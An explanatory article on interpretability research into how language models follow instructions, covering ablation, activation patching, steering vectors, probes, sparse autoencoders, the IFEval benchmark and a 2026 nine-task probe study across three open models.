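# How instruction-following in language models depends on neurons, attention heads and activation directions

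## What does it mean for instruction-following to depend on a component?

Instruction-following is the ability of a language model to do what a prompt asks, for instance to give the antonym of a word or to answer in exactly ten words. A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time, and developers train it further before release so that it carries out requests. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, want to know which parts of the network this ability depends on. They usually disturb a part while the model runs and check which instructions the model then fails to follow. If the disturbance causes failures, they say that the ability depends on that part.

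Studies disagree about how models follow instructions. Earlier studies reported that a single direction in a model's internal activity predicts, across many kinds of instruction, whether the model will comply. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, examined nine tasks, found "sparse, asymmetric" dependencies between them and concluded that there is no universal mechanism. "Depend", "sparse" and "asymmetric" are technical terms here, and two of them have more than one technical meaning.

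### Heads, neurons and the residual stream

Almost every current large language model is a transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the open models in the nine-task study, uses 4,096 numbers per token and has 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron), and neither overwrites the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. At any depth, then, the vector at a token position is a plain sum:

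x = embedding + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂ + …

This running sum is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, an experimenter can remove one term and run the rest of the network on what remains.

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and each add their own output. Heads move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the tokens so far, transforms their vectors, and adds the weighted sum to the current token's vector. Because the request comes before the response, it can influence the response only through attention. A few heads have a function that people can identify. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "January" into "February" in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though these heads also have other functions.

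The MLP part works on one position at a time. Its units are neurons, and each neuron computes a single number, its activation, which sets how strongly it adds a particular vector to the stream. According to Elhage and colleagues, each layer usually has four neurons for every dimension of the stream. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below therefore outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one, so they cannot each have their own dimension. The individual entries of the vector also have no special status, because rotating the whole stream, along with the weights that interact with it, would not change what the model does. Researchers therefore look for information along directions, which are combinations of many entries. If d is a vector of length one, the dot product x·d (multiply matching entries, then add the results) gives the amount of d in x.

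### Two abilities under one name

Before any extra training, a language model continues text. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with suitable responses. *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, a 2025 paper on very simple directives, credits this training with large gains in performing tasks from a description, without worked examples in the prompt. The paper also found the resulting performance fragile, with statistically significant drops when the labels of multiple-choice options were changed from letters to numbers or Roman numerals.

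Models trained to follow instructions also keep their earlier tendency to continue a pattern. To set the two tendencies against each other, Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, gave models an instruction, such as to answer in a particular language, and then filled the conversation with ready-made assistant turns that followed a competing pattern. If changing only the option labels can lower a model's score, then the intact model, which is the baseline in removal experiments, may already fall short of perfect compliance by an amount that varies with the prompt.

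Researchers also use "instruction-following" for two different abilities. In some studies, the prompt names a task with a right or wrong answer. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) uses tasks of this kind: looking up the value that belongs to a key, attributing a quotation and selecting a letter. In other studies, the prompt sets a constraint, a checkable requirement on the response, and almost any content that meets it is acceptable. Rocchetti and Ferrara's nine tasks are mostly of this second kind. They include writing sentences with a given number of characters, producing JSON objects (a structured data format), avoiding a certain word and writing reviews with a positive sentiment. There is no strong reason to expect the same components to serve both abilities, since a model finishes a one-word antonym almost as soon as it starts writing but must keep to a ten-word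 limit throughout its response.

A model that correctly labels a review when asked may be following the request, or it may be doing what it usually does with reviews. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) separates these possibilities by pairing the same input with two instructions, a standard one and one that sets a different objective. A model that still gives the ordinary correct answer under the different objective has not followed the instruction. Ablation results are ambiguous in a similar way. A model that stops producing antonyms after losing a head may have lost the ability to follow the instruction, or only its access to the words it needs.

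### IFEval

Researchers in this area often use constraints because a short program can check whether a response meets them. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual benchmark, IFEval, which has 541 prompts covering 25 kinds of verifiable instruction. These include word and paragraph counts, required and forbidden keywords, JSON output, all lower case, a fixed closing phrase and no commas. To make the prompts, the team appended one to three such instructions to a base request, used few-shot prompting to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, and then edited the results by hand. For example, one prompt combines a question about who built the first artificial ice rink with an instruction to answer in fewer than 487 words.

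Scoring uses either a strict or a loose check. The strict check runs on the response as written. The loose check runs on eight versions of it, made by keeping or removing the formatting asterisks, the first line and the last line in every combination, and passes the response if any version passes. This lets a good answer pass when it opens with "Sure, here it is:", but it also produces some false passes on word counts. Either check can be scored by prompt, where one missed instruction fails the whole prompt, or by single instruction. GPT-4 in November 2023 satisfied 76.89% of prompts and 83.57% of single instructions under the strict check. Developers still report these scores. The August 2026 report on *Jais 2* (2026), a family of open Arabic-centric models, uses both checks and both ways of counting.

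The benchmark has limits that matter for experiments on model internals. Its prompts typically contain at most three constraints, which *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) argues is too few to show how compliance breaks down as constraints accumulate. Rocchetti and Ferrara object to splitting the base request from the appended instruction, because the resulting labels often ignore whether the response answers the whole prompt. For example, an essay about volcanoes with no commas passes the no-comma check even if the user asked for a poem about rivers. A classifier trained on such labels learns to detect commas, and perhaps learns little about whether a response does what the prompt asks.

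### Taking a part out

Ablation means running the model without the contribution of some component. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, allow a component to be a neuron, a direction, an attention head or an entire layer, and measure its importance by the gap in performance between the intact model and the ablated one. The later layers still need some value where the component's output used to be, however, and the experimenter has to choose it:

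- Zero ablation puts in zeros.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over many inputs.
- Resampling ablation puts in the component's output on some other input, drawn at random.

Zero, mean and resample ablation all remove the information a component carried about the current prompt, but they replace it with different things. Suppose a neuron's activation is usually near 5. Zero ablation gives the later layers a value they rarely received in training. Mean ablation gives them 5, which is typical. Resample ablation might give them 6.2, which is also typical but carries information about the wrong prompt. Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the effect of the misleading substitute "spoofing", and only deletion reflects what the component was contributing.

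Most of the damage measured when a component is ablated can come from spoofing, where the replacement value misleads the rest of the model. Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component. They compared it with the usual replacements in GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model, on sentences that the model has to complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, their constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling.

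The ranking of ablation methods also varies. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B. The intact model predicted the next token with 60.05% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 49.71% when activations were replaced with their means and 48.03% when they were replaced with zeros, but to between 17.93% and 27.01% with resampled values. Their resampling drew on random characters, random tokens or generated text, which is harsher than the usual practice of drawing on similar prompts. Even so, a claim that removing a head cuts compliance by a third means little without knowing what replaced the head's activations.

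Removing a direction takes a little algebra. To project a unit vector d out of an activation x, compute how much of d the activation contains and subtract exactly that:

x' = x − (x·d)d

With x = (3,4) and d = (1,0), the dot product is 3, so x' = (3,4) − 3(1,0) = (0,4). This removes the part of x along d and leaves the part at right angles to d unchanged. The result depends heavily on d. With d = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 5 and the same x becomes (0,0), because x lies entirely along that direction. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, one projection leaves 4,095 dimensions intact, and an experimenter can project out more directions one after another. Projection is in effect zero ablation applied to a direction. If activations normally contain a large and steady amount of d, setting it to zero can spoof (give later layers a misleading value) as well as delete information.

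### Putting a part in

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". One runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves a component's output, then runs the Colosseum prompt with that component's output replaced by the saved value, and observes how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, patching changes only what the component carries about the landmark, whereas ablation would disturb everything it carries, including the information that the sentence is in English. For instructions, a natural pair would be "Give the antonym of hot" and "Give the synonym of hot", which differ only in the task.

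In steering, the experimenter adds a chosen vector v to the residual stream, h' = h + v, and lets the model continue. The test needs no second run. Often v comes from pairs of prompts with and without an instruction. The addition is exact at the layer where v is added, but later layers respond to it non-linearly. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the architecture therefore guarantees nothing about the eventual effect, and that steering has to be judged by its measured results.

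Those results need a control, because steering along random directions can also raise compliance. *Who is In Charge?* found this in a study of conflicts between the developer's instructions and the user's. A gain in compliance is evidence about a particular vector only if random vectors of the same size raise it less.

### Necessary and sufficient

If removing a component breaks a behaviour, the component was necessary for that behaviour on the prompts tested and with the kind of ablation used. If copying a component's activation into a run that lacks the behaviour restores the behaviour, the activation was sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

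Suppose a component C makes the model write JSON only when component A signals that the user wants JSON *and* component B signals that the answer is about to begin. Ablating either A or B removes the JSON, so both appear necessary. But patching A alone into a prompt where both signals are missing has no effect, because B's signal is still absent, so A looks irrelevant by this test. Now suppose instead that A and B both signal that the user wants JSON, and *either* is enough for C. Patching in A then restores the JSON, while ablating A alone has no effect because B still provides the signal. Some attention heads in real models do compensate when another head fails, so an ablation without effect is weak evidence that a component plays no part.

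A second problem with sufficiency tests is that a late component can pass because of work done earlier in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the pair into "Prize". Patching the neuron's activation alone restores the answer, because that activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". Steering shows sufficiency in an even looser sense. It shows that a vector can produce the behaviour, but the model may normally produce it by some other route.

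The choice of metric also affects which components appear to matter. IFEval checks are pass or fail, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such metrics can miss a component that contributes without changing the outcome, or attribute the whole effect to whichever component happens to change the outcome. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the prompt could lead to different interpretability results.

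### Sparse and asymmetric

A task's dependency is sometimes called sparse if only a few heads or neurons matter for the task. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025), for example, looks for small sets of neurons tied to particular kinds of instruction. In the nine-task study, "sparse" describes pairs of tasks and means that removing what one task uses harms few of the others. These claims are independent. If all nine tasks depended on a single attention head, each task's dependency would be as sparse as possible, but removing that head would harm all nine tasks, so the dependencies would not be sparse in the second sense.

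Task A depends asymmetrically on task B if removing what B uses harms A more than removing what A uses harms B. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for three tasks: keeping to a word count, writing in a formal register and staying on a topic. Each cell gives the harm to the row's task when an experimenter removes the information belonging to the column's task. Harm is the share of above-chance performance lost, so a fall from 90% to 70% on a test where guessing scores 50% counts as 0.5.

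| Hypothetical case | Harmed task | Word count removed | Register removed | Topic removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared mechanism | Word count | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| | Register | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| | Topic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Separate mechanisms | Word count | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Register | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| | Topic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Sparse one-way link | Word count | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
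| | Register | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| | Topic | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

If the tasks share one mechanism, removing the information for any task also removes it for nearly all the others, so cells throughout the block are high. If the tasks use separate mechanisms, each removal affects only its own task, so only the diagonal cells are high. In the last block, a single off-diagonal cell is high. It shows a one-way link, because topic loses 0.6 when the register information is removed, while register loses nothing when the topic information is removed.

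Actual results fall between these patterns. *Weight Patching* (2026) traces six kinds of IFEval instruction to individual heads and neurons, and describes a common overall organisation with partly different components for each task. Even a full block would not be conclusive, because an ablation crude enough to damage the model in general would also fill every cell.

### Harm to a probe and harm to the output

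One way to measure the harm in the table is with a probe, a small classifier that learns to read some property from a model's activations, such as whether a response meets its constraint. The experimenter records activations, erases certain directions from them and checks how much worse the probe performs. Rocchetti and Ferrara did this by passing a fixed set of responses through each model, projecting one task's information out of the resulting activations, and testing another task's probe on what remained. They did not have the models generate text after the erasure.

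The alternative is to make the change while the model is running. The later layers then compute on the altered vector, the model writes a response, and a checker such as IFEval's scores it. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* measures effects this way, by swapping activations at the keyword tokens and counting how often the model's answer changes.

An ablation can remove a probe's signal without changing the model's output, if the later layers never used that signal or had another copy of it. It can also garble the model's prose while leaving the recorded property readable by the probe. *Instructions Shape Production of Language, not Processing* (2026) reports that, across five yes-or-no judgement tasks, the task information that probes could read at the input tokens correlated only weakly with what the models did.

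So the 0.6 in the table could measure harm to a probe or harm to the output. In the first case, removing the register directions makes a classifier for on-topic writing lose more than half of its advantage over guessing. In the second, it makes the model's writing start to drift off topic.

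## Is there a single direction in the activations for following instructions?

Suppose a single direction d in a language model's residual stream represented whether the model will follow an instruction. The dot product of the activations with d would be higher before responses that comply than before responses that fail, whether the prompt asks for JSON, a word count or a formal tone. Adding d to the activations would raise compliance with all of these constraints, and projecting d out would lower it. Researchers have reported a single direction for at least one other behaviour, refusing harmful requests.

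Rocchetti and Ferrara argue against a single direction for following instructions. They cite two earlier papers as evidence for one, but those papers support different claims. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, found a direction that predicts compliance on new tasks but not on new types of instruction. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, raised compliance by steering, but used a separate vector for each instruction.

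### Predicting compliance before the response

Heo and colleagues tested whether a model's activations can be used to predict if its response will follow the instructions. IFEval is poorly suited to this because each type of instruction comes with only a few requests of its own, so a probe might learn to recognise the requests instead. They therefore built a simpler dataset, IFEval-simple, which pairs each of five types of instruction with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé or a joke about a programmer. The instructions tell the model to include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a keyword a given number of times, leave placeholders to fill in, or end with a given phrase.

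They ran these prompts through four open models: two sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 mini. They then trained linear probes to separate the cases where the model complied from the cases where it failed. A linear probe gives each activation x the score w·x + b, and the learned vector w is the candidate direction, which they call the instruction-following dimension. One of the positions they probed comes after the model has read the prompt but before it has written anything. A probe at this position cannot simply look for the keyword in the response. (Rocchetti and Ferrara found almost no signal this early.)

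AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the probes separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen successful case a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On tasks not seen in training, the probes reached 0.77, 0.83, 0.74 and 0.88 in the four models.

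Heo and colleagues also steered the model by moving its activations along the direction. This raised compliance by a few percentage points, more than random directions did, without making the responses worse. Together, these results are good evidence for a shared signal, because the same direction helps predict success with five different instructions and on unfamiliar tasks, and steering along it changes what the model writes.

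The evidence for a single direction is weaker when the type of instruction is new. Heo and colleagues trained probes on four of the five types and tested them on the fifth, and the scores fell to near chance. If the probes had found a general signal for compliance, they should have scored well on the fifth type too, especially since the types are not very different from one another (three of them concern keywords). The paper therefore supports a direction that covers familiar types of instruction, but not one that covers instructions in general.

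A probe could also get good scores on new tasks and chance scores on new types just by recognising the type of instruction. Suppose a model complies with 90 of 100 requests to include a keyword, but only 20 of 100 requests to end with a given phrase. A probe that gives every keyword prompt a high score and every end-phrase prompt a low one will reach an AUROC of 0.85, even though it cannot predict which keyword prompts will fail. Tested only on prompts of a single new type, it will give them all much the same score and do no better than chance.

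This explanation fits the published numbers well. Success rates in IFEval-simple vary a great deal between instruction types. The rates that Heo and colleagues list imply that a predictor given only the instruction type would reach an AUROC of about 0.81, 0.85, 0.79 and 0.91 in the four models, slightly above the actual probes in each case. This calculation assumes that they pooled all five types when they computed AUROC. If they did, the scores on new tasks are weak evidence that the probes detect anything about compliance beyond the instruction type. Computing AUROC within each type on new tasks would distinguish the two explanations.

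The steering result is harder to explain this way, because there is no obvious reason why a direction that only labels the type of instruction would improve compliance. But Heo and colleagues tested the direction on the same five instruction types they derived it from, so the gain does not show that it would help with a sixth. They also found that the direction was more closely related to how a prompt was phrased than to how difficult the task or the instruction was. Perhaps it partly reflects whether a prompt is worded in a way the model handles well. Such a direction could be useful across many tasks without representing compliance itself.

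### One vector for each instruction

Stolfo and colleagues started from the instruction itself. To obtain a vector for JSON output, they paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same requests plus an instruction to answer in valid JSON. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, subtracted the activation without the instruction from the activation with it, and averaged the differences over many requests:

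v = average of (x with instruction − x without instruction)

Averaging cancels much of what is particular to Messi or any other subject and keeps what the instruction adds. Dividing v by its length gives a unit vector u. Steering adds c·u to the stream at one layer, at every token position. For format instructions, c is chosen so that the activation's component along u matches the average for prompts containing the instruction. If that average is 8 and the current component is 3, c is 5.

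They tested the method on Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, using 163 IFEval prompts about format, in which they included the language of the response. When they left the instruction out of the prompt, the models met the constraint about 10% of the time by accident, for instance by writing a sentence that happened to need no comma. Steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt, the models already complied 60% to 90% of the time, and steering noticeably increased compliance in two of the four.

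The method worked much better for some constraints than for others. Phi-3 improved considerably at writing in lower case and at highlighting parts of its answer. The gains were less reliable when the instruction specified a closing sentence, because that sentence differed from prompt to prompt. The vector was an average over all the prompts, so it could represent the general instruction to end with a set phrase but not the phrase itself.

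The team derived a brevity vector from instructions such as "The answer should be brief" and varied its strength. In response to one request for a movie plot, the model wrote 324 words without steering, 81 at a strength of 20 and 23 at a strength of 40. On 200 requests with a limit of one to five sentences, the vector improved compliance at every limit. The model still had to get the sentence limit from the prompt.

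Each keyword needed its own vector, which Stolfo and colleagues could make from only 20 examples. Adding the vector made the word appear more often. Vectors built from instructions *not* to use a word also favoured that word, so the researchers instead subtracted the vector for including it. The difference in activations between prompts with and without "do not use the word *step*" therefore mostly represented *step*, and anything it represented about complying was too weak to outweigh the word.

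Other checks also indicate that these steering vectors represent particular instructions. One is to multiply a vector by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token. The highest-scoring tokens included brackets and "JSON" for the JSON vector, common German words for the German vector, and "Islam" and "Pakistan" for the Urdu vector.

It is still possible that the vectors have a part in common. Suppose each one is a sum of a shared component s and a specific component t:

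v(JSON) = s + t(JSON)

v(lower case) = s + t(lower case)

If s and the specific components all have the same length and are at right angles to one another, any two instruction vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one.) If s is zero, the similarity is zero. The steering results fit either case, because each test used the vector that matched the desired constraint.

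The experiments without an instruction in the prompt show that the specific part matters, because a general push towards compliance cannot make a model write JSON without an instruction to do so. To find evidence of a shared part, one would have to put the lower-case instruction in the prompt and steer with the JSON vector or, better, with an average of vectors for many other instructions. Even a shared part might only reflect the presence of an extra sentence, because the vectors come from subtracting activations for prompts without instructions from those for longer prompts, which all contain an extra sentence of a similar kind.

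Stolfo and colleagues also steered Phi-3 with two vectors at once and improved compliance with both constraints, such as writing in lower case and avoiding a particular word. They added the vectors at different layers because earlier work had largely failed to merge several steering vectors into one. The result is what one would expect if the instructions had separate representations that interfere little with each other.

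GPT-4o judged responses slightly less thorough with steering, though putting the instruction in the prompt reduced thoroughness about as much. In a few cases, the steered model repeated itself or wrote nonsense. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes such oversteering and sensitivity to the chosen settings as common weaknesses of steering methods.

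### Features from sparse autoencoders

A vector such as v(JSON) is a single object, and averaging gives no hint of what it is made of. Sparse autoencoders offer one way of taking it apart. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

The d's are the dictionary directions, usually called features. The a's measure how strongly each feature is active, and b is a constant. The dictionary has many more features than the residual stream has dimensions, for example 65,536 features for a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Training minimises the reconstruction error, usually with a penalty on total activity, so that only a few of the a's are above zero for any one activation. Researchers hope that each feature then represents something a person can recognise.

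If two instructions shared a mechanism, some of the same features might be active for both. *SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for the features behind instructions to translate into one of three languages, summarise or include a keyword. It compared 800 pairs of prompts with and without the instruction, and ranked each feature by how often it was inactive without the instruction and active with it. It then steered the model by adding the top features to its activations, each at its average strength.

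When the researchers built an ordinary difference vector from a single wording of an instruction, it hardly worked for other wordings. So they wrote each instruction in six ways, in several languages, and looked for features that responded to all of them. If a vector for "translate into French" can be tied to one phrasing, then success on prompts with similar phrasing is not enough to show that it represents the instruction.

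No single feature was enough to make Gemma 2 2B translate into French. He et al. tried the top-ranked feature and another that is active on text about translating between languages, and each gave an accuracy of zero. Results stayed near zero with fewer than five features, improved at around ten and were best at fifteen, where about 25% of responses fully followed the instruction. Results declined when more features were used.

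The use of fifteen features doesn't rule out a single direction, because adding fifteen fixed vectors at fixed strengths has exactly the same effect as adding their sum. The experiment shows only that none of the single features tried from this dictionary was enough. The number fifteen also depends partly on the dictionary, since sparse autoencoders tend to split one concept into several features, as He and colleagues point out.

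He and colleagues report a "loose accuracy" of about 70% with fifteen features. This measure is very different from the loose check in IFEval, because it counts responses that mention the instruction without carrying it out. One response that passed begins "French Translation:" and continues in English with a request to translate the translation. Only the stricter figure of 25% measures whether the model followed the instruction.

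Steering worked best at the last layer. Steering one layer earlier reduced loose accuracy from 64% to 33%, and steering at the layers before that mostly produced repetitive or irrelevant text. No heads or neurons come after the last layer, so features added there can only shift the scores of the next token. One of the top features raises the scores of "French", "France" and "Paris". Adding this feature may well produce French-sounding text without engaging whatever the model normally uses to follow a translation request.

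Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives*, applied sparse autoencoders to interactive stories. In their tests, a user tries to draw the model away from an instruction such as keeping a story realistic. They had a language model rewrite stories so that one version follows the instruction and the other violates it. Then they appended a keyword such as "realistic" to each version and compared the features active at that word. (They call these features neurons, but they are entries in the autoencoder's dictionary and not neurons of the model.)

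They kept equal numbers of features for following and for violating the instruction, and searched automatically for the strength to use for each feature. The model itself scored compliance, needless refusals and quality. On their own set of 1,212 stories, this raised the compliance rate by a factor of 2.3 to 3 in the three models they tested.

Zhao and colleagues kept both groups of features because they think following an instruction is not simply the opposite of violating it. For example, a ghost can make a story unrealistic, but suppressing ghosts is different from adding realistic detail. If they are right, this counts against the instruction-following dimension, which puts success at one end of a line and failure at the other. A linear probe will find the best such line whether or not the model represents compliance that way.

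Neither method shows whether instructions share features, because both choose features separately for each instruction and would work whether or not the resulting lists overlapped. He and colleagues plot how the features within each task vary together, but they do not report how much the lists for French, summarising and keywords overlap. That overlap would be better evidence for or against a shared mechanism than the number of features on each list.

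### Other constraints, other tasks and other models

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) comes closer to finding a shared direction that controls output. It studies prompts in which two instructions conflict, for example one for JSON and one for plain text. The experimenters trained a probe for each of four such conflicts in Llama 3.1 8B and averaged the four probe directions into one vector. Adding this vector at one layer raised their measure of genuine compliance over a set of different constraints from 0.132 to 0.530.

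But the mean of the four directions could work even if they had nothing in common. If they were at right angles to one another, their mean would contain a quarter of each, and a large enough multiple of it would push the activations a good way along all four. The experiment shows that the four directions can act together without cancelling out. To show that they share a component, one would take the mean of three and test it on the fourth, much as Heo and colleagues did with their probes.

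*How Language Models Choose Sides* also tests another direction, the difference between the average activations for the two outcomes. This direction separated the outcomes better than any other candidate at the same layer, but steering with it brought compliance only to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a direction can be used to control a model's behavior.

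*Who is In Charge?* describes a vector built from conflicts between roles and intended to strengthen the developer's instructions against the user's. Instead, it seemed to strengthen instruction-following whichever role the instruction came from, as a shared direction would. But the evidence comes from case studies, and the measured effects partly resembled those of random changes.

Most other tests of transfer keep the constraint fixed and vary something else. *RealControlBench* (2026), for instance, tests whether steering alone can impose a constraint on new questions when the instruction is removed from the prompt. It covers five kinds of constraint, including capitalisation, length and punctuation. A good score would show that the vector for a constraint transfers to other questions, but the five kinds of constraint could still have unrelated vectors.

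Even this kind of transfer is imperfect. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) applied vectors for style and format traits to summaries and emails. In both models tested, the vectors for second-person narrative and for text structured with headers lost much of their effect, while the vector for a tweet-like style had more effect. So a vector may depend on the task as well as the constraint, and the claim that one direction works for all constraints and tasks would then need even stronger evidence.

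Stolfo and colleagues took format vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 and applied them to the base versions, which have not had that training. The vectors worked, and in the 2B model they worked better than vectors from the base model itself. This suggests that instruction tuning builds on directions the base model already uses, or at least leaves them in place.

Instruction vectors do not transfer easily between models of different sizes, whose residual streams have different dimensions. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a learned map to carry these vectors between the 2B and 9B models. The transferred vectors generally gave weak results, although they still improved on no steering for some instructions. If a vector for JSON output works in two models, this shows that the models have something in common, but not whether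 different instructions do.

### Sufficient, but is it necessary?

Stolfo and colleagues' format vectors provide stronger evidence of sufficiency than usual, because they set the amount of each direction to its normal level on prompts with the instruction. When experimenters instead increase the strength until the output changes, it is less clear that the effect is related to normal processing.

Another difficulty is that a vector might raise compliance across many constraints by changing some simple property of the response. The brevity vector that cut a movie plot from 324 words to 23 would presumably also help a model avoid commas, leave out a forbidden word and stay under a word limit, because a short response has fewer chances to break these constraints. An experimenter who saw only the IFEval scores could mistake it for a general compliance direction. Testing the vector on opposing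 constraints, such as a minimum and a maximum length, would reveal the mistake.

Showing that a model needs a direction requires removing it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this for a behaviour other than instruction following, in which responses derail. The experimenters first produced the behaviour by adding a direction. They then projected that direction out of the residual stream at all 80 layers, since later layers might otherwise write it back in. Derailed responses fell from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed responses. The direction was therefore necessary for most of the behaviour, but not all of it.

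No one appears to have published a test of this kind for a general compliance direction. In the closest experiment, Heo and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount of their direction from the activations, which is different from removing it. If an activation has 2 units of the direction, projecting the direction out leaves 0, while subtracting 5 units leaves −3, which may act on later layers as a strong signal for something else. The model could therefore fail after the subtraction even if it hadn't been using the direction before.

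A proper test would project the direction out during generation and measure compliance with many kinds of constraint, including some not used to find the direction. It would compare the damage with that from projecting out random directions, and check that the model still answers ordinary requests well. If compliance fell for all kinds of constraint while ordinary answers stayed good, that would be strong evidence for a shared direction. If it fell only for the five types in IFEval-simple, the direction would affect those types but not instruction-following in general.

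## What did the nine-task study of 2026 test and find?

Rocchetti and Ferrara used probes, which don't change what a model writes, to test whether instruction-tuned models have one signal, the same for every task, that a response is meeting its instruction. The alternative is that models draw on separate skills, such as counting for a word limit and judging tone for a formal style. Neither Heo and colleagues nor Stolfo and colleagues had measured what happens to one constraint when the information for another is missing.

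In a preprint from April 2026, Rocchetti and Ferrara tested three predictions that would follow if a single signal tracked compliance across all nine tasks. One probe trained on all nine tasks should do about as well as nine separate probes, and a probe trained on word counts should also work on JSON. Erasing the information that reveals compliance with one task should make the probes for all the other tasks fail.

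### Nine tasks and a fixed set of responses

The three models are Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Gemma 2 2B IT and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They have roughly 8 billion, 2 billion and half a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The tasks cover structure, vocabulary, meaning and style:

| Task | What the prompt can ask for | How a response is checked |
|---|---|---|
| Character count | 30, 50, 100, 140, 200 or 280 characters | Length of the text |
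| Word count | Any number of words from 2 to 21 | Number of words |
| Term inclusion | One of 16 words, such as "dog", "the" or "recipe" | Whether the word occurs |
| Term exclusion | Avoiding one of the same 16 words | Whether the word is absent |
| JSON format | An object about one of ten subjects, such as an animal or a sport | Whether the text parses as JSON |
| Topic | World news, sports, business or technology | Labels in a news dataset |
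| Sentiment | Positive or negative | Labels in film and product reviews |
| Register | Formal or informal | Labels in a text-editing dataset |
| Toxicity | Toxic or non-toxic | Labels in a dataset of online comments |

For each task, the researchers wrote five prompt templates and filled in the options. Four language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen1.5 7B and Mistral 7B) wrote responses, and the researchers added sentences from existing text collections. They then passed each prompt and response through the model under study and recorded its activations. The model processes the response as if it had written it, even if another model or a person did. This method lets the researchers include prompts for toxic comments, which an instruction-tuned model might refuse to answer.

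Rocchetti and Ferrara created the failed responses by pairing prompts with correct responses to other options of the same task. For example, they paired a prompt asking for five words with a 20-word sentence and labelled it a failure. These failures make up half of all the examples and are as fluent as the successes, so a probe cannot separate the two by spotting broken text.

It also stops a probe from relying on the response alone. A glowing review is a success if the prompt asked for a positive review and a failure if it asked for a negative one. If both cases are equally common, the label can't be predicted from the review alone or from the prompt alone. A linear probe that could read only "asked for positive" and "is positive", as two separate facts, would classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. It could score above 75% only if the model itself had compared the request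 with the response.

If the swap draws evenly from the 20 possible word counts, a failed response misses its target by seven words on average, and only one in ten misses by a single word. A probe could therefore do well with only a rough estimate of length, by detecting responses that are far too long or too short.

For JSON, a response that is correct for another option is still valid JSON but describes the wrong subject, such as a vehicle when the prompt asked for an animal. Unless the failures also include malformed JSON, the JSON probe is trained to detect the right subject rather than valid formatting.

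For term exclusion, swapping often produces no failure, because a sentence that avoids "smoker" usually avoids "recipe" as well. The word check would have to catch these cases, or many good responses would be labeled as failures.

### Specialist and general probes

Rocchetti and Ferrara trained specialist probes on one task each and a general probe on all nine. They used 70% of the data for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The labels are balanced, so guessing scores 0.5.

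The general probe had a mean accuracy of 0.72 in Llama, 0.68 in Gemma and 0.63 in Qwen. Rocchetti and Ferrara write that general probes "consistently underperform" the specialist probes, and infer that the tasks share little. "Consistently" is too strong, because the general probe matches or beats some of the specialist probes on these averages.

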